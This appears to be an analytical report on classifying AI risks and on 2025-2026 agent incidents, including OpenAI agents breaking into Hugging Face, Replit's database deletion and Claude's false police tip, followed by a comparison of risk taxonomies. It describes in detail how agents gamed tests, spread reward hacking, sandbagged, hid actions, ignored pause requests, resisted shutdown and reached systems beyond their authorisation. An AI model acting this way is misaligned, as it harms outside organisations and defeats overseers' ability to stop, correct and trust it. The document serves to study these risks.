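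Researchers have also studied whether models behave differently when they can tell that they are being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research examined several models, including o3 and o4-mini, for covert rule-breaking. The models' written reasoning often mentioned the possibility of a test. When the researchers varied this awareness, the models acted covertly less often if they were aware of the test than if they were not. Bengio and colleagues describe other experiments in which models scored lower than usual on ability tests when they had information that a high score would lead to restrictions.

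A study by Williams and colleagues, cited by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, examined models that learn from users' approval. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else normally. A tester could easily miss this, because a random sample of 50 users has about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of including no vulnerable users.

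The UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, both old models now, on the steps a system would need to copy itself to new computers and keep running. Models at that time could not reliably complete some key steps, such as passing cloud computing companies' identity checks.

Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that AI systems did not consistently show the abilities needed for loss of control outside the laboratory. When models misbehaved in tests, they usually failed in basic ways or the researchers caught them. Loss of control would also require several of these abilities together, over a long period. But the length of task that agents can complete had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate it would have grown about 2.7-fold by December, so their statement that agents reliably fail on longer tasks is already dated.

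### How cheating spreads among agents

The experiments above examined one model at a time, but companies increasingly have agents work in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents pick up rule-breaking from one another. Its 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. Vaid fixed each experiment's design and main analysis in advance, which makes it harder to select flattering results afterwards.

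Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests for its code. One test accepted only a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told agents not to work around the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the faulty test or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat by making its code pass that test.

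Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Of those in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the teams' instructions, which said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to single agents, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the teams' instructions, 4 of 68 agents did.

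Once agents could see an accepted cheat in the record, nearly all of them cheated. The table gives results from several of the experiments, all run with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| A teammate's cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
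| An accepted cheat, with an honest agent's warning in the team chat | 82% |
| A cheat with no label, with the same warning | 20% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

Vaid offers two explanations, and both are probably true. Agents may treat acceptance as permission, which would explain why changing only the label changed the result so much. The record also shows agents a method that works, which would explain why many of them copied cheats that the reviewer had rejected.

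Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network cheated in every round, and the work carried no label showing whether the system had accepted it. The share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, the share after three rounds was 12%.

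The models differed greatly. With an accepted cheat in view, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, an encouraging sign that copying a cheat is not inevitable. But this doesn't show that one company's models are generally safer. In another study that Vaid cites, Hu and colleagues found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

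None of this was a loss of control in IST's sense, because Vaid could end any experiment at any time. The agents did break a rule, which would be enough under the Senate bill. The results are relevant because they include attempts at correction, and catching one agent did not always stop others from cheating. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw its decisions went on to cheat.

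Handing the next problem to a fresh agent worked much better as a correction. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, even though the record for the new problem was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% among agents that had started with an empty record. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Clearing the record is therefore not enough by itself, but clearing it and giving the next task to a fresh agent is a fairly good remedy, as long as the cheating has not entered a shared memory or the training data of later models.

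### Do contrived tests say anything about deployment?

Researchers often design these tests to produce bad behaviour. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism. Vaid gave every agent a test that no correct program could pass, and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Sceptics can fairly object that few employers give such orders or tests. Bengio and colleagues also warn that laboratory behaviour may not carry over to real use.

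Palisade's 79% rate describes o3's resistance to shutdown in one situation, which the researchers chose because they suspected it would cause trouble. The objection is therefore right that the rate does not show how often o3 would have resisted shutdown in ordinary offices.

But the tests can still show that a behaviour is possible. Carmakers run crash tests even though crashes are rare, because they want to know what happens in one. A company that runs millions of agent sessions will eventually give some of them conflicting instructions or a faulty test. Vaid's set-up is also less artificial than it looks. The agents used released models, their instructions forbade cheating, and the sentence that set off the first cheats described an automatic check that accepts code when it passes, which is quite normal in software work.

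Artificial tests can also make models look safer than they are. OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models broke rules less often when they recognised a test. If models can tell that a scenario is fake, as sceptics say, that is a reason to trust good results less as well as bad ones.

The experiments are good evidence that models can resist correction and spread rule-breaking, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens at work. Measuring that requires observing real use, so IST's working group recommends continuous monitoring after deployment. In December 2026, after agents had broken out of tests and reached real systems, Verma (2026) argued in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control had not kept up with what AI can do.

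Even good detection is not enough unless somebody acts on what it finds. This weakens the sceptics' other argument, that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Vaid's reviewer detected nearly every cheat, but the rejected code stayed in the record, where other agents could copy it. Vaid did not test whether deleting the code would have stopped the spread.

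## Were the agent incidents of 2025 and 2026 system failures or losses of control?

Since July 2025, AI agents have deleted a live database, broken into another company's systems and sent the police a false tip about a murder. Nobody who made or ran the agents wanted any of this, so all three were system failures. People disagree about whether any of them was also a loss of control. European officials are looking into whether OpenAI and Anthropic broke the law.

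### Replit's deleted database, July 2025

The software company Replit sells an AI agent that writes and runs code for its customers. NDTV reports that during a 12-day coding experiment by Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, the agent deleted his live database, which held real records. According to the AI Incident Database's *Replit* page, this happened during a code freeze and after repeated instructions to make no changes. The agent also made up data and test results.

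Lemkin then tried to recover the records. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that the agent had told him the database could not be rolled back to an earlier version because it had destroyed every version. But the rollback worked. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent might have invented its answer or not known the recovery options.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" in posts about the incident. He said the company had begun to separate live databases from the ones programmers experiment on, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. He also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation.

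The false answer about the rollback could have done more damage than the deletion. If Lemkin had believed it, he would have given up on data he could still recover. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, lists the outcome as permanent data loss. Anyone who classified the case from that entry alone would wrongly judge the deletion irreversible.

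### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces this incident to training runs in May and June 2026. The company says it had meant many of the agents to work alone and offline, but they found ways to leave one another messages and reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the people who handled it did not know how much the agents were communicating. They treated the outage as a security problem in one service, closed the gaps they knew about and rebuilt the service. By 8 July the agents were online again and had a new message board.

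OpenAI was testing how well the models could find and exploit software flaws, and it had deliberately given them fewer safeguards than its public products have. Each task had a hidden answer for the agent to retrieve. Most of the agents had already cheated to get the right answer, but they expected the grading program to check how they had found it. While looking for a way to pass that check, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's version of the grading program never made the check, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

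From 11 July the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They obtained a limited amount of private data and copied some of it to a public page. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had found an intrusion. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm only on 19 July, by which time agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The company began stopping the tests that day, linked them to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day and announced its part in the incident on 21 July.

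METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated without payment from OpenAI. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) quotes one of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra, who expected to find that a few agents had got out. Her team found that 1,200 agents had been communicating and 700 of them had worked together to attack Hugging Face. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

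Afterwards OpenAI quarantined the weights of the research model that had done most of the damage, delayed its most advanced training runs and restricted internet access during tests. It also put more computing power into monitoring the models' written reasoning.

### Anthropic's false police tip, disclosed in October 2026

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of misbehaviour by its Claude models. The models had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got around limits on their tool for fetching web pages.

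One of the forms was for sending the Philadelphia police tips about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and it came to the page with this form on 18 July. Claude wrote that it might have information, and that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that Claude's instructions forbade logging in, making purchases and several other actions, but "did not rule out form submissions".

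The police website marked the tip as spam, so no detective spent time on it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and shut down the testing process responsible. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, and the department called the delay "unacceptable". The company has since turned off live internet access in all its internal tests until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

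Anthropic says the cases in the report had "minimal real-world impact". That is true of the tip, because the police website's spam filter stopped it.

The company considers these cases much less serious than the ones it had disclosed on 30 July. In cybersecurity tests between April and July, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three outside organisations. European officials are interested in those intrusions, not the police tip.

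### The system-failure reading

Many headlines called these agents "rogue". Techdirt calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides more important issues, such as how the testers set up the tests.

Anthropic's intrusions are the best example. Claude's instructions said that everything around it was a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic explains that a misunderstanding with its testing partner had left internet access available, and that Claude treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. The programmers of the Mars Polar Lander had also worked from wrong information, in their case about what a signal meant. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), another AI-generated entry, classes the case as a malfunction caused by misconfiguration. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*, which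 covers a later search that found four models had reached the internet, similarly blames the "evaluation supply chain" rather than four separate failures by models.

Other incidents happened because agents were permitted to do more than anyone intended. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) discusses a test that the UK's AI Security Institute ran 122 times. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unapproved actions on the live internet. One agent invented several identities to persuade a real programmer to accept malicious code. The test environment worked as its builders had planned, but it let the agents do more than the institute had meant to authorise. The same explanation fits Replit, whose agent had access to a live database, and the police tip, which no instruction ruled out.

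It does not fit the Hugging Face case, as Bhushan acknowledges. He contrasts the British test with OpenAI's, in which the models got around the barriers. OpenAI can still be criticised for weak barriers, but nobody had left access open by mistake.

Even in Anthropic's case, the set-up was only part of the cause. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says Anthropic does not believe the incidents were "operational issues alone". The company found two recurring faults in how the models behaved. One was biased reasoning, in which Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

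*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) reports that one model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it recognised that the account it had reached had nothing to do with the exercise. If a model could recognise this from inside the faulty set-up, the set-up cannot fully explain why others carried on.

Ken Archer, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra make a more philosophical objection to the term "rogue" in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer, 2026). They think the idea of a rogue AI contradicts itself, because it requires a system intelligent enough to handle any situation yet unable to notice when a literal reading of its orders has become absurd. A truly general intelligence would question the order. They argue that language models cannot, because they only extend a "plot"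 that somebody else has begun. On this view, the attack on Hugging Face showed the limits of the models' intelligence rather than a will of their own.

OpenAI's records both support and complicate this. Some agents wrote down doubts. One called the attack on Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized", then weighed that against the goal of solving the task. Another paused over running unauthorised code until a different agent posted the word "GO" and a six-minute deadline. Archer could reply that writing down a doubt is not the same as reconsidering a plan, but Hugging Face's security staff would have faced the same problem either way. An agent that cannot question its plan may be harder to stop than one that can, because nobody can persuade it to change course.

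The critics are right about the word, but that doesn't determine whether the incidents were system failures or losses of control. Loss of control, as defined here, depends on whether people could stop the system, and they may be unable to stop an agent even if it has no will of its own.

### The loss-of-control reading

OpenAI's description of the incident is fairly close to this reading. The company calls it a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed" if they lack proper safeguards.

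The strongest evidence for a loss of control is that after the outage, OpenAI cut off the agents' access and, as a side effect, cleared their messages, yet the agents recovered both within days. This looks like a failed correction, but the people who made the repairs were trying to fix a service and did not know the agents needed correcting. Once OpenAI knew, on 19 July, it was able to stop the tests and lock away the model.

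Verma would say that this is the problem. The laboratories moved quickly to tighten security after the summer, but "we can't contain or control what we can't see." The timing of the incidents supports her. OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's servers for eight days before OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm, and by then Hugging Face had already disclosed the breach publicly. Anthropic began the investigation that uncovered its own intrusions only because OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic admits that it had relied mostly on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Detection worked better in the British test, where an agent's unusual network traffic set off the institute's security alert.

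In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) accepts the word "rogue" but distinguishes four meanings: breaking out of test environments, breaking into other people's systems, full escape, and what he calls insider infiltration. Agents have already done the first two, while the last two are still hypothetical. He worries that people who confuse these will overreact to some incidents and underreact to others. The attack on Hugging Face involved both breaking out and breaking in. The agents reached other companies' computers, but OpenAI could end the attack because it still held the model directing them.

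People also disagree about what the agents were trying to do. In July, Axios concluded that both companies' models had stayed focused on their tests and had not pursued goals of their own. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI still gave much the same explanation in August. But OpenAI's August account also describes agents that stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. This suggests that trying to pass the tests doesn't fully explain their behavior, though it was still far from a plan to take over anything. The agents got in one another's way, and some ignored requests to pause.

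### The compliance reading and the European inquiry

As of 6 December 2026, the European Commission had not opened a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing to open one into each company. Proceedings could begin in December or slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

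The European Commission's AI Office sent those requests in October, when *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was already investigating. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On security, the office asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The Commission also wanted to know whether the intrusions had affected any organisations in the EU.

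The main legal obstacle is the AI Act's exemption for research. Some lawyers think it covers these tests, because both companies' models were being tested when they broke into other systems. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

There is a good reason for such an exemption. Developers have to test dangerous abilities somewhere, and a law that punished them for every bad result would encourage them to test less. But that reason covers experiments that stay in the laboratory. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in one, and the intrusion cost it the same as if the agents had belonged to a paying customer. If the lawyers are right, the Act is weakest where developers run their most capable models with the fewest safeguards. (Losing the AI Act would not leave officials without any law, since some of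 the American states suing OpenAI have included the break-ins in their claims.)

A finding against the companies would make the incidents compliance failures in addition to the other categories they belong to. The agents would be no more controllable if the exemption were found to apply.

### The four questions applied to the incidents

The table applies the four sorting questions to each case. Anthropic's earlier intrusions have their own row because they are part of the European inquiry.

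| Incident | Did a person mean harm? | Did the system do what its makers and operators intended? | Did anyone breach a duty? | Could people still stop, correct or reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent deletes a live database | No | No | No breach established | Yes, the rollback worked |
| OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face's systems | No | No | Disputed | Yes, once OpenAI noticed |
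| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | No | No | Disputed | Yes, once Anthropic noticed |
| Claude sends the police a false tip | No | No, though its instructions allowed forms | No breach established | Yes, and the spam filter caught it |

All four incidents were system failures, and two may turn out to be compliance failures as well. None was malicious use. OpenAI and Anthropic asked their models to attack computer systems, but only as an exercise.

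The real disagreement is over the last column. The words "once OpenAI noticed" can support either side, depending on what "loss of control" means. The next table shows the verdict under three meanings: an agent crossed a limit, as in the Senate bill; people could not have stopped it even if they had tried; or people could not stop it in practice because they did not know about it.

| Incident | Time until the operator noticed | It crossed a limit | Nobody could have stopped it | Nobody knew to stop it |
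|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Apparently the same day | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI | 8 days from the first code on Hugging Face's servers | Yes | No | Yes, for 8 days |
| Claude's intrusions | About three months for the earliest | Yes | No | Yes, for up to three months |
| Police tip | 72 days | Doubtful | No | Yes, for 72 days |

If crossing a limit is enough to count as a loss of control, at least three of the four incidents qualify. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* uses a test of this kind to catalogue 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. It scores each case on how far the agent overreached and how much it deceived people, and 25 of the 44 involve both. The catalogue is a useful record of misbehaviour, but neither score measures whether anyone could stop the agent, so a case's inclusion doesn't show that it was a loss of control.

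If loss of control means that people could not have stopped the system, none of the incidents qualifies.

The third meaning is the closest to Verma's concern, and it has some appeal because people can't stop something they don't know is happening. But it gives strange results. A false tip in a spam folder would be a longer loss of control than an attack by 700 agents. Every undiscovered bug would also be a loss of control, including a misread prescription that sits in the hospital's records over a weekend.

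A better rule would depend on why nobody knew what the agent was doing. If the operator was not looking, the agent was still controllable, and the operator should look more often. If the agent hid its actions, it took away people's chance to stop it, and the case is much closer to a loss of control. In the British test, one agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after somebody challenged it in public. Replit's agent gave Lemkin a false reason not to try the rollback, although he may be right that it didn't know better.

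By this rule, the attack on Hugging Face is a borderline case. OpenAI missed the early signs mostly because of how it was organised. One team had seen the message board, but the people in charge of the response did not understand its significance. On the evidence so far, the attack was a severe system failure that people were slow to notice, rather than a loss of control. Slightly more concealment, or a copy of the model running elsewhere, would change that classification.

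### What evidence would settle each case

The most useful evidence about the OpenAI incident would be complete logs from 19 July onwards, when the company began to stop the tests. They would show whether every agent halted when OpenAI told it to, and whether anything the agents had left on other companies' servers kept running. METR's investigation cannot settle this, because it mostly covered 7 to 13 July. It also didn't cover the agents' earlier behaviour in training or their later intrusion into OpenAI's own network, so the public depends on OpenAI's account of both. Techdirt reports that OpenAI seems to have known for months, without saying so, that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages.

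Logs from before the alarm would help to show whether the agents concealed anything. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic about the company's own intrusions, the office of US Representative Casar asks whether anyone collected network logs of the tests and who was responsible for reviewing them. It also asks, for the second time, whether anyone had noticed unusual traffic before 23 July. If logs existed and nobody read them, the delay was the operator's fault, but it would be much more worrying if careful reviewers read them and saw nothing wrong.

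Researchers could find out whether the set-up or the model was at fault by repeating the tests with the set-up corrected. If Claude never attacks a real system when its instructions describe the environment accurately, the misconfiguration was probably the main cause. If it still does, the fault is in the model. Anthropic has agreed to give METR access to its employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the intrusions, which should help. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks, and the two can extend it.

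OpenAI accidentally ran a crude version of this experiment when it closed the gaps it knew about and the agents found new ones. This suggests that better barriers alone would not have been enough. The tasks may have been part of the problem. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test (22%), yet those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board during the attack. This fits Vaid's experiments, in which agents cheated on a test that no honest program could pass. OpenAI could run the same tasks again and let the agents report that a task is impossible without losing marks. If the break-outs then stopped, the remedy would be fairly easy to apply.

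Such experiments need enough runs to give a meaningful result. In the British test, agents misbehaved in about 8% of runs. At that rate, a researcher would need about 35 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, so ten clean runs after a repair would be weak evidence that the repair worked. Detecting something as rare as the police tip might take thousands of runs.

Anthropic could repeat the tip task with an explicit ban on submitting forms. There is already some reason to doubt that a ban would be enough. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes another case from the same report, in which a model submitted forms to a government website "instead of stopping before submission". Anthropic attributes most of the cases to what it calls persistence, where Claude works around a restriction when it cannot finish a task. The company is changing Claude's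 training to make this less likely.

Replit's case would be the easiest to settle. The company could tell its agent to observe a code freeze, give it a copy of a database, and count how often it changes something anyway. Separating the live database protects customers whether or not the agent obeys, but only a test like this would show whether it now does.

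## Do the four categories cover all AI risks, and are they separate?

People usually expect a classification to be complete, so that every case fits a category, and separate, so that no case fits two. The ABO blood groups come close, since nearly everyone has exactly one of the types A, B, AB and O. The four categories of AI risk are not complete, because a company that lawfully replaces its translators with AI fits none of them, although the translators have lost their income. They may not be separate either, because the attack on Hugging Face was a system failure and may turn out to be a compliance failure too.

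Adding a category called "other" makes any list complete, but it doesn't describe the cases in it. Putting each case in the first category that fits makes the categories in any list separate, but it loses information. If system failure came first on the list, someone investigating a system failure at a hospital would have nowhere to record that the hospital had also skipped a compulsory test.

### Gaps and overlaps among the four categories

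The four categories do not cover all AI risks, and they overlap. The four yes-or-no sorting questions help to show where. They have 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of answers, and as long as each question has a clear answer, every case has exactly one set. The sets of answers therefore cover every case without overlapping.

Two of the 16 sets fit none of the four categories. In both, nobody meant harm, the system did what its makers and operators intended, and nobody breached a duty. The two sets differ in whether people can still stop the system. They can in the translators' case, but not in the case of the hospital that relied on a well-behaved agent for five years and whose staff no longer know how to order medicine by hand.

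Risks that fit more than one category are more common than risks that fit none. Almost every loss of control is also a system failure or malicious use, because a system that exceeds its authorised limits is either doing something its makers and operators didn't intend or following instructions from one of them.

### How other schemes divide the subject

Bengio and colleagues sort risks by how the harm comes about: somebody misuses a system, a system malfunctions, or widespread use changes society and the economy. They call the harms of widespread use "systemic risks", a term that has a different meaning in EU law. They have no category for compliance failure, and they count loss of control as a malfunction, which is reasonable because nearly every loss of control begins as one.

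They say that their categories are "not exhaustive or mutually exclusive". For example, they discuss manipulation under malicious use, but include people who become dependent on a chatbot even though nobody meant to harm them. The 2026 edition also leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition covered, to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems.

In 2023, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues divided catastrophic AI risks by cause into malicious use, AI races, organisational risks and rogue AIs. None of the four categories in this report covers AI races, in which competition pushes companies or countries to release unsafe systems. Organisational risks include accidents caused by a company's poor safety culture. They are broader than compliance failure in one way, because a company can have a poor safety culture without breaking any rule. They are also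 narrower, because a missing document that harms nobody is a compliance failure but not a catastrophe.

The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's main AI standards body, TC260, sorts risks into three groups by where they come from. Inherent risks come from weaknesses in the models, data and computers. Application risks arise when people use AI carelessly or maliciously. Derivative risks are effects on social structure, the environment, culture and ethics, and may include AI escaping human control.

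Bengio and colleagues class a system that nobody can stop as a malfunction, while TC260 groups it with changes to society. Both choices make sense, because Bengio and colleagues are considering what went wrong in the machine and TC260 is considering how an escape would affect everyone else.

TC260's groups overlap too. Models that break out of tests and into outside systems appear both among the inherent risks, as an example of unexpected behaviour, and among the application risks, as an example of cyberattacks that agents carry out on their own initiative. Someone counting incidents under this scheme could count the attack on Hugging Face twice.

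The Chinese scheme once had the same gap as the four categories. The 2024 version had only inherent and application risks, and TC260 added derivative risks in 2025, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The first version did mention employment, but Sheehan and Singer (2025) call the reference "brief and ambiguous" in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. The second version warned plainly of a large fall in demand for traditional labour. Having a group for such effects may have made them easier to write about, though AI had also improved in the meantime.

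### The MIT grid

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere, is the largest attempt to bring order to these schemes. It collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing documents and found that people use the same name for different risks and different names for the same risk. "Privacy", for example, might refer to a model leaking its training data or to government surveillance. The Senate bill and IST likewise use "loss of control" for very different events.

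Slattery and colleagues built two classifications. One lists 24 types of risk, such as fraud, environmental harm and power centralisation. The other sorts each risk by its cause, in three parts:

- Entity: whether a decision or action by a human or by an AI system causes the risk.
- Intent: whether the risk is an expected or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal.
- Timing: whether the risk occurs before or after deployment.

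Each part also has an "other" option, for risks that fit neither answer or whose description is too vague. This makes the causal classification complete and its categories separate in principle, but about a fifth of the risks have no clear human or AI cause, and about 30% have no clear intent. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks come from people and AI systems acting together, so choosing between the two is a simplification. In Anthropic's intrusions, for example, people left the internet connected and the models misread the evidence that it was real.

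They have not yet tested whether outsiders would sort new risks in the same way. Such agreement matters as much as the wording of the categories, because limiting each incident to one category helps little if two assessors choose different ones.

On this grid, "intentional" covers any expected outcome of pursuing a goal, so it does not require malice and can apply to an AI system. The table places the four categories on the grid but leaves out timing.

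| Cause | Expected outcome | Unexpected outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Human decision or action | Malicious use, such as the employee who orders opioids to sell | Some system failures, such as a test that people set up wrongly |
| AI decision or action | Some losses of control, such as an agent that evades a shutdown to finish its task | Most system failures, such as the misread prescription, and other losses of control |

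Compliance failure is missing from the table because it can occur in every cell. iTutorGroup, which the US government accused of programming its software to reject older applicants, would go in the top left. A hospital that forgets a compulsory test goes in the top right. If the agent misreads a unit and the hospital had a duty to check the agent's orders, the hospital's compliance failure goes in the bottom right. If the agent evades a shutdown and the developer had promised a working stop control, the developer's compliance failure goes in the bottom left.

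This happens because malicious use, system failure and loss of control describe what people and machines did, while compliance failure means that someone broke a rule. The compliance category is useful for enforcing rules, but it can overlap with the other three, just as a vehicle can be both a car and illegally parked.

Compliance failure is still worth having as a category because it records whether anyone was obliged to prevent the harm, which the MIT grid can't do. A grid that sorts only by cause would group a company that broke the law with one that did exactly the same thing before the law existed.

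The timing part of the grid shows another weakness in earlier work, its focus on deployed systems. Of the risks that Slattery and colleagues could sort, 62% occur after deployment and only 13% before it. They warned that this focus might hide threats that arise during development. A few months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them. The four categories don't depend on timing, so they apply equally well to a test and to a finished product.

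### Harms with no breach, fault, attacker or escaped system

The translators' case is better left outside malicious use, which means it fits none of the four categories. The employer knew that the translators would lose their income, so the MIT grid would class the case as a human cause with an expected outcome, in the same cell as the opioid thief. But the employer wanted cheaper translations, and would have been just as happy if the translators had found better jobs the next day. If every expected harm counted as malicious, a shop that wins customers from a rival would be malicious too.

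How much work AI will displace is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that early evidence showed no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations such as writing. Economists disagree about whether new jobs will make up for the losses. A classification of AI risks should include job displacement despite this uncertainty.

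Power can also become concentrated lawfully. Workers can bargain because their employers need them, and governments need citizens to pay taxes and staff their offices. If AI does the work instead, a strike loses much of its force. A few companies could gain a great deal of influence by selling reliable AI products that customers freely choose.

Damage to public debate is the hardest of these harms to see. Suppose a thousand residents each ask a chatbot to write to the council about a new road. The residents are real and the letters are accurate, but the council can no longer judge how strongly people feel by the trouble they took to write. No letter is harmful by itself, so examining them one at a time would not reveal the harm.

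A more familiar worry about AI and debate, that false content will flood social media, has less support so far than people might expect. Bengio and colleagues cite a finding that only around 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media was AI-generated. Much of that worry fits the four categories anyway, since spreading lies on purpose is malicious use.

A fifth category, systemic risk, could cover harms that arise from widespread use across society, including mass unemployment, lawful concentration of power and the thousand letters. But it would create new overlaps. For example, if a hundred hospitals share a model and all order the wrong dose on the same night, the harm fits under both system failure and systemic risk.

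It would still leave some gaps. If one company replaces fifty translators with AI and no other company follows, fifty people lose their jobs, but the harm is not systemic because it comes from a single deployer. Some would call this ordinary business rather than an AI risk. They may be right, but the example shows that whether the categories are complete depends on what one counts as an AI risk.

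Slattery and colleagues' figures suggest that documents on AI risk usually leave some risks out. The documents they reviewed covered an average of 8 of the 24 types of risk, and the broadest covered 20. Only 7% included risks from several AI agents interacting, a type of risk that soon materialized when 700 agents attacked Hugging Face together.

### What 272 experts ranked highest

The gaps would matter less if the missing risks were minor. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about this in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

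The experts estimated how severe the harm from each of the 24 types of risk in the MIT repository would be over the next five years if organisations and governments did no more about AI than they already do. They used a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Each expert also separately chose the three risks that concerned them most. The table combines the top five from both lists.

| Risk | Mean severity | Share choosing it as a top concern | Closest of the four categories |
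|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.6% | None; an ability could lead to several |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | Outside the top five | None |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 26.8% | Malicious use |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 23.5% | None |
| False information that AI spreads inadvertently | 3.44 | Outside the top five | System failure |
| Disinformation and influence | Outside the top five | 22.1% | Malicious use |
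| Loss of a shared sense of reality | Outside the top five | 21.6% | None |

Three of the seven risks that worried the experts most fall largely outside the four categories, because competition, power centralisation and the loss of a shared reality can all happen without a breach of the rules, a fault, an attacker or an escaped system. Compliance failure is not among the seven because it was not one of the 24 risks the experts could choose from. The closest option was "governance failure", which refers to inadequate rules rather than broken ones.

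The order within the list means very little. The five highest severity scores differ by only 0.05, and experts rated severity only in fields they knew, so each risk had a different panel of 34 to 163 people. The two lists also differ sharply in places. Overreliance on AI, for example, ranked eighth among top concerns but twentieth by severity.

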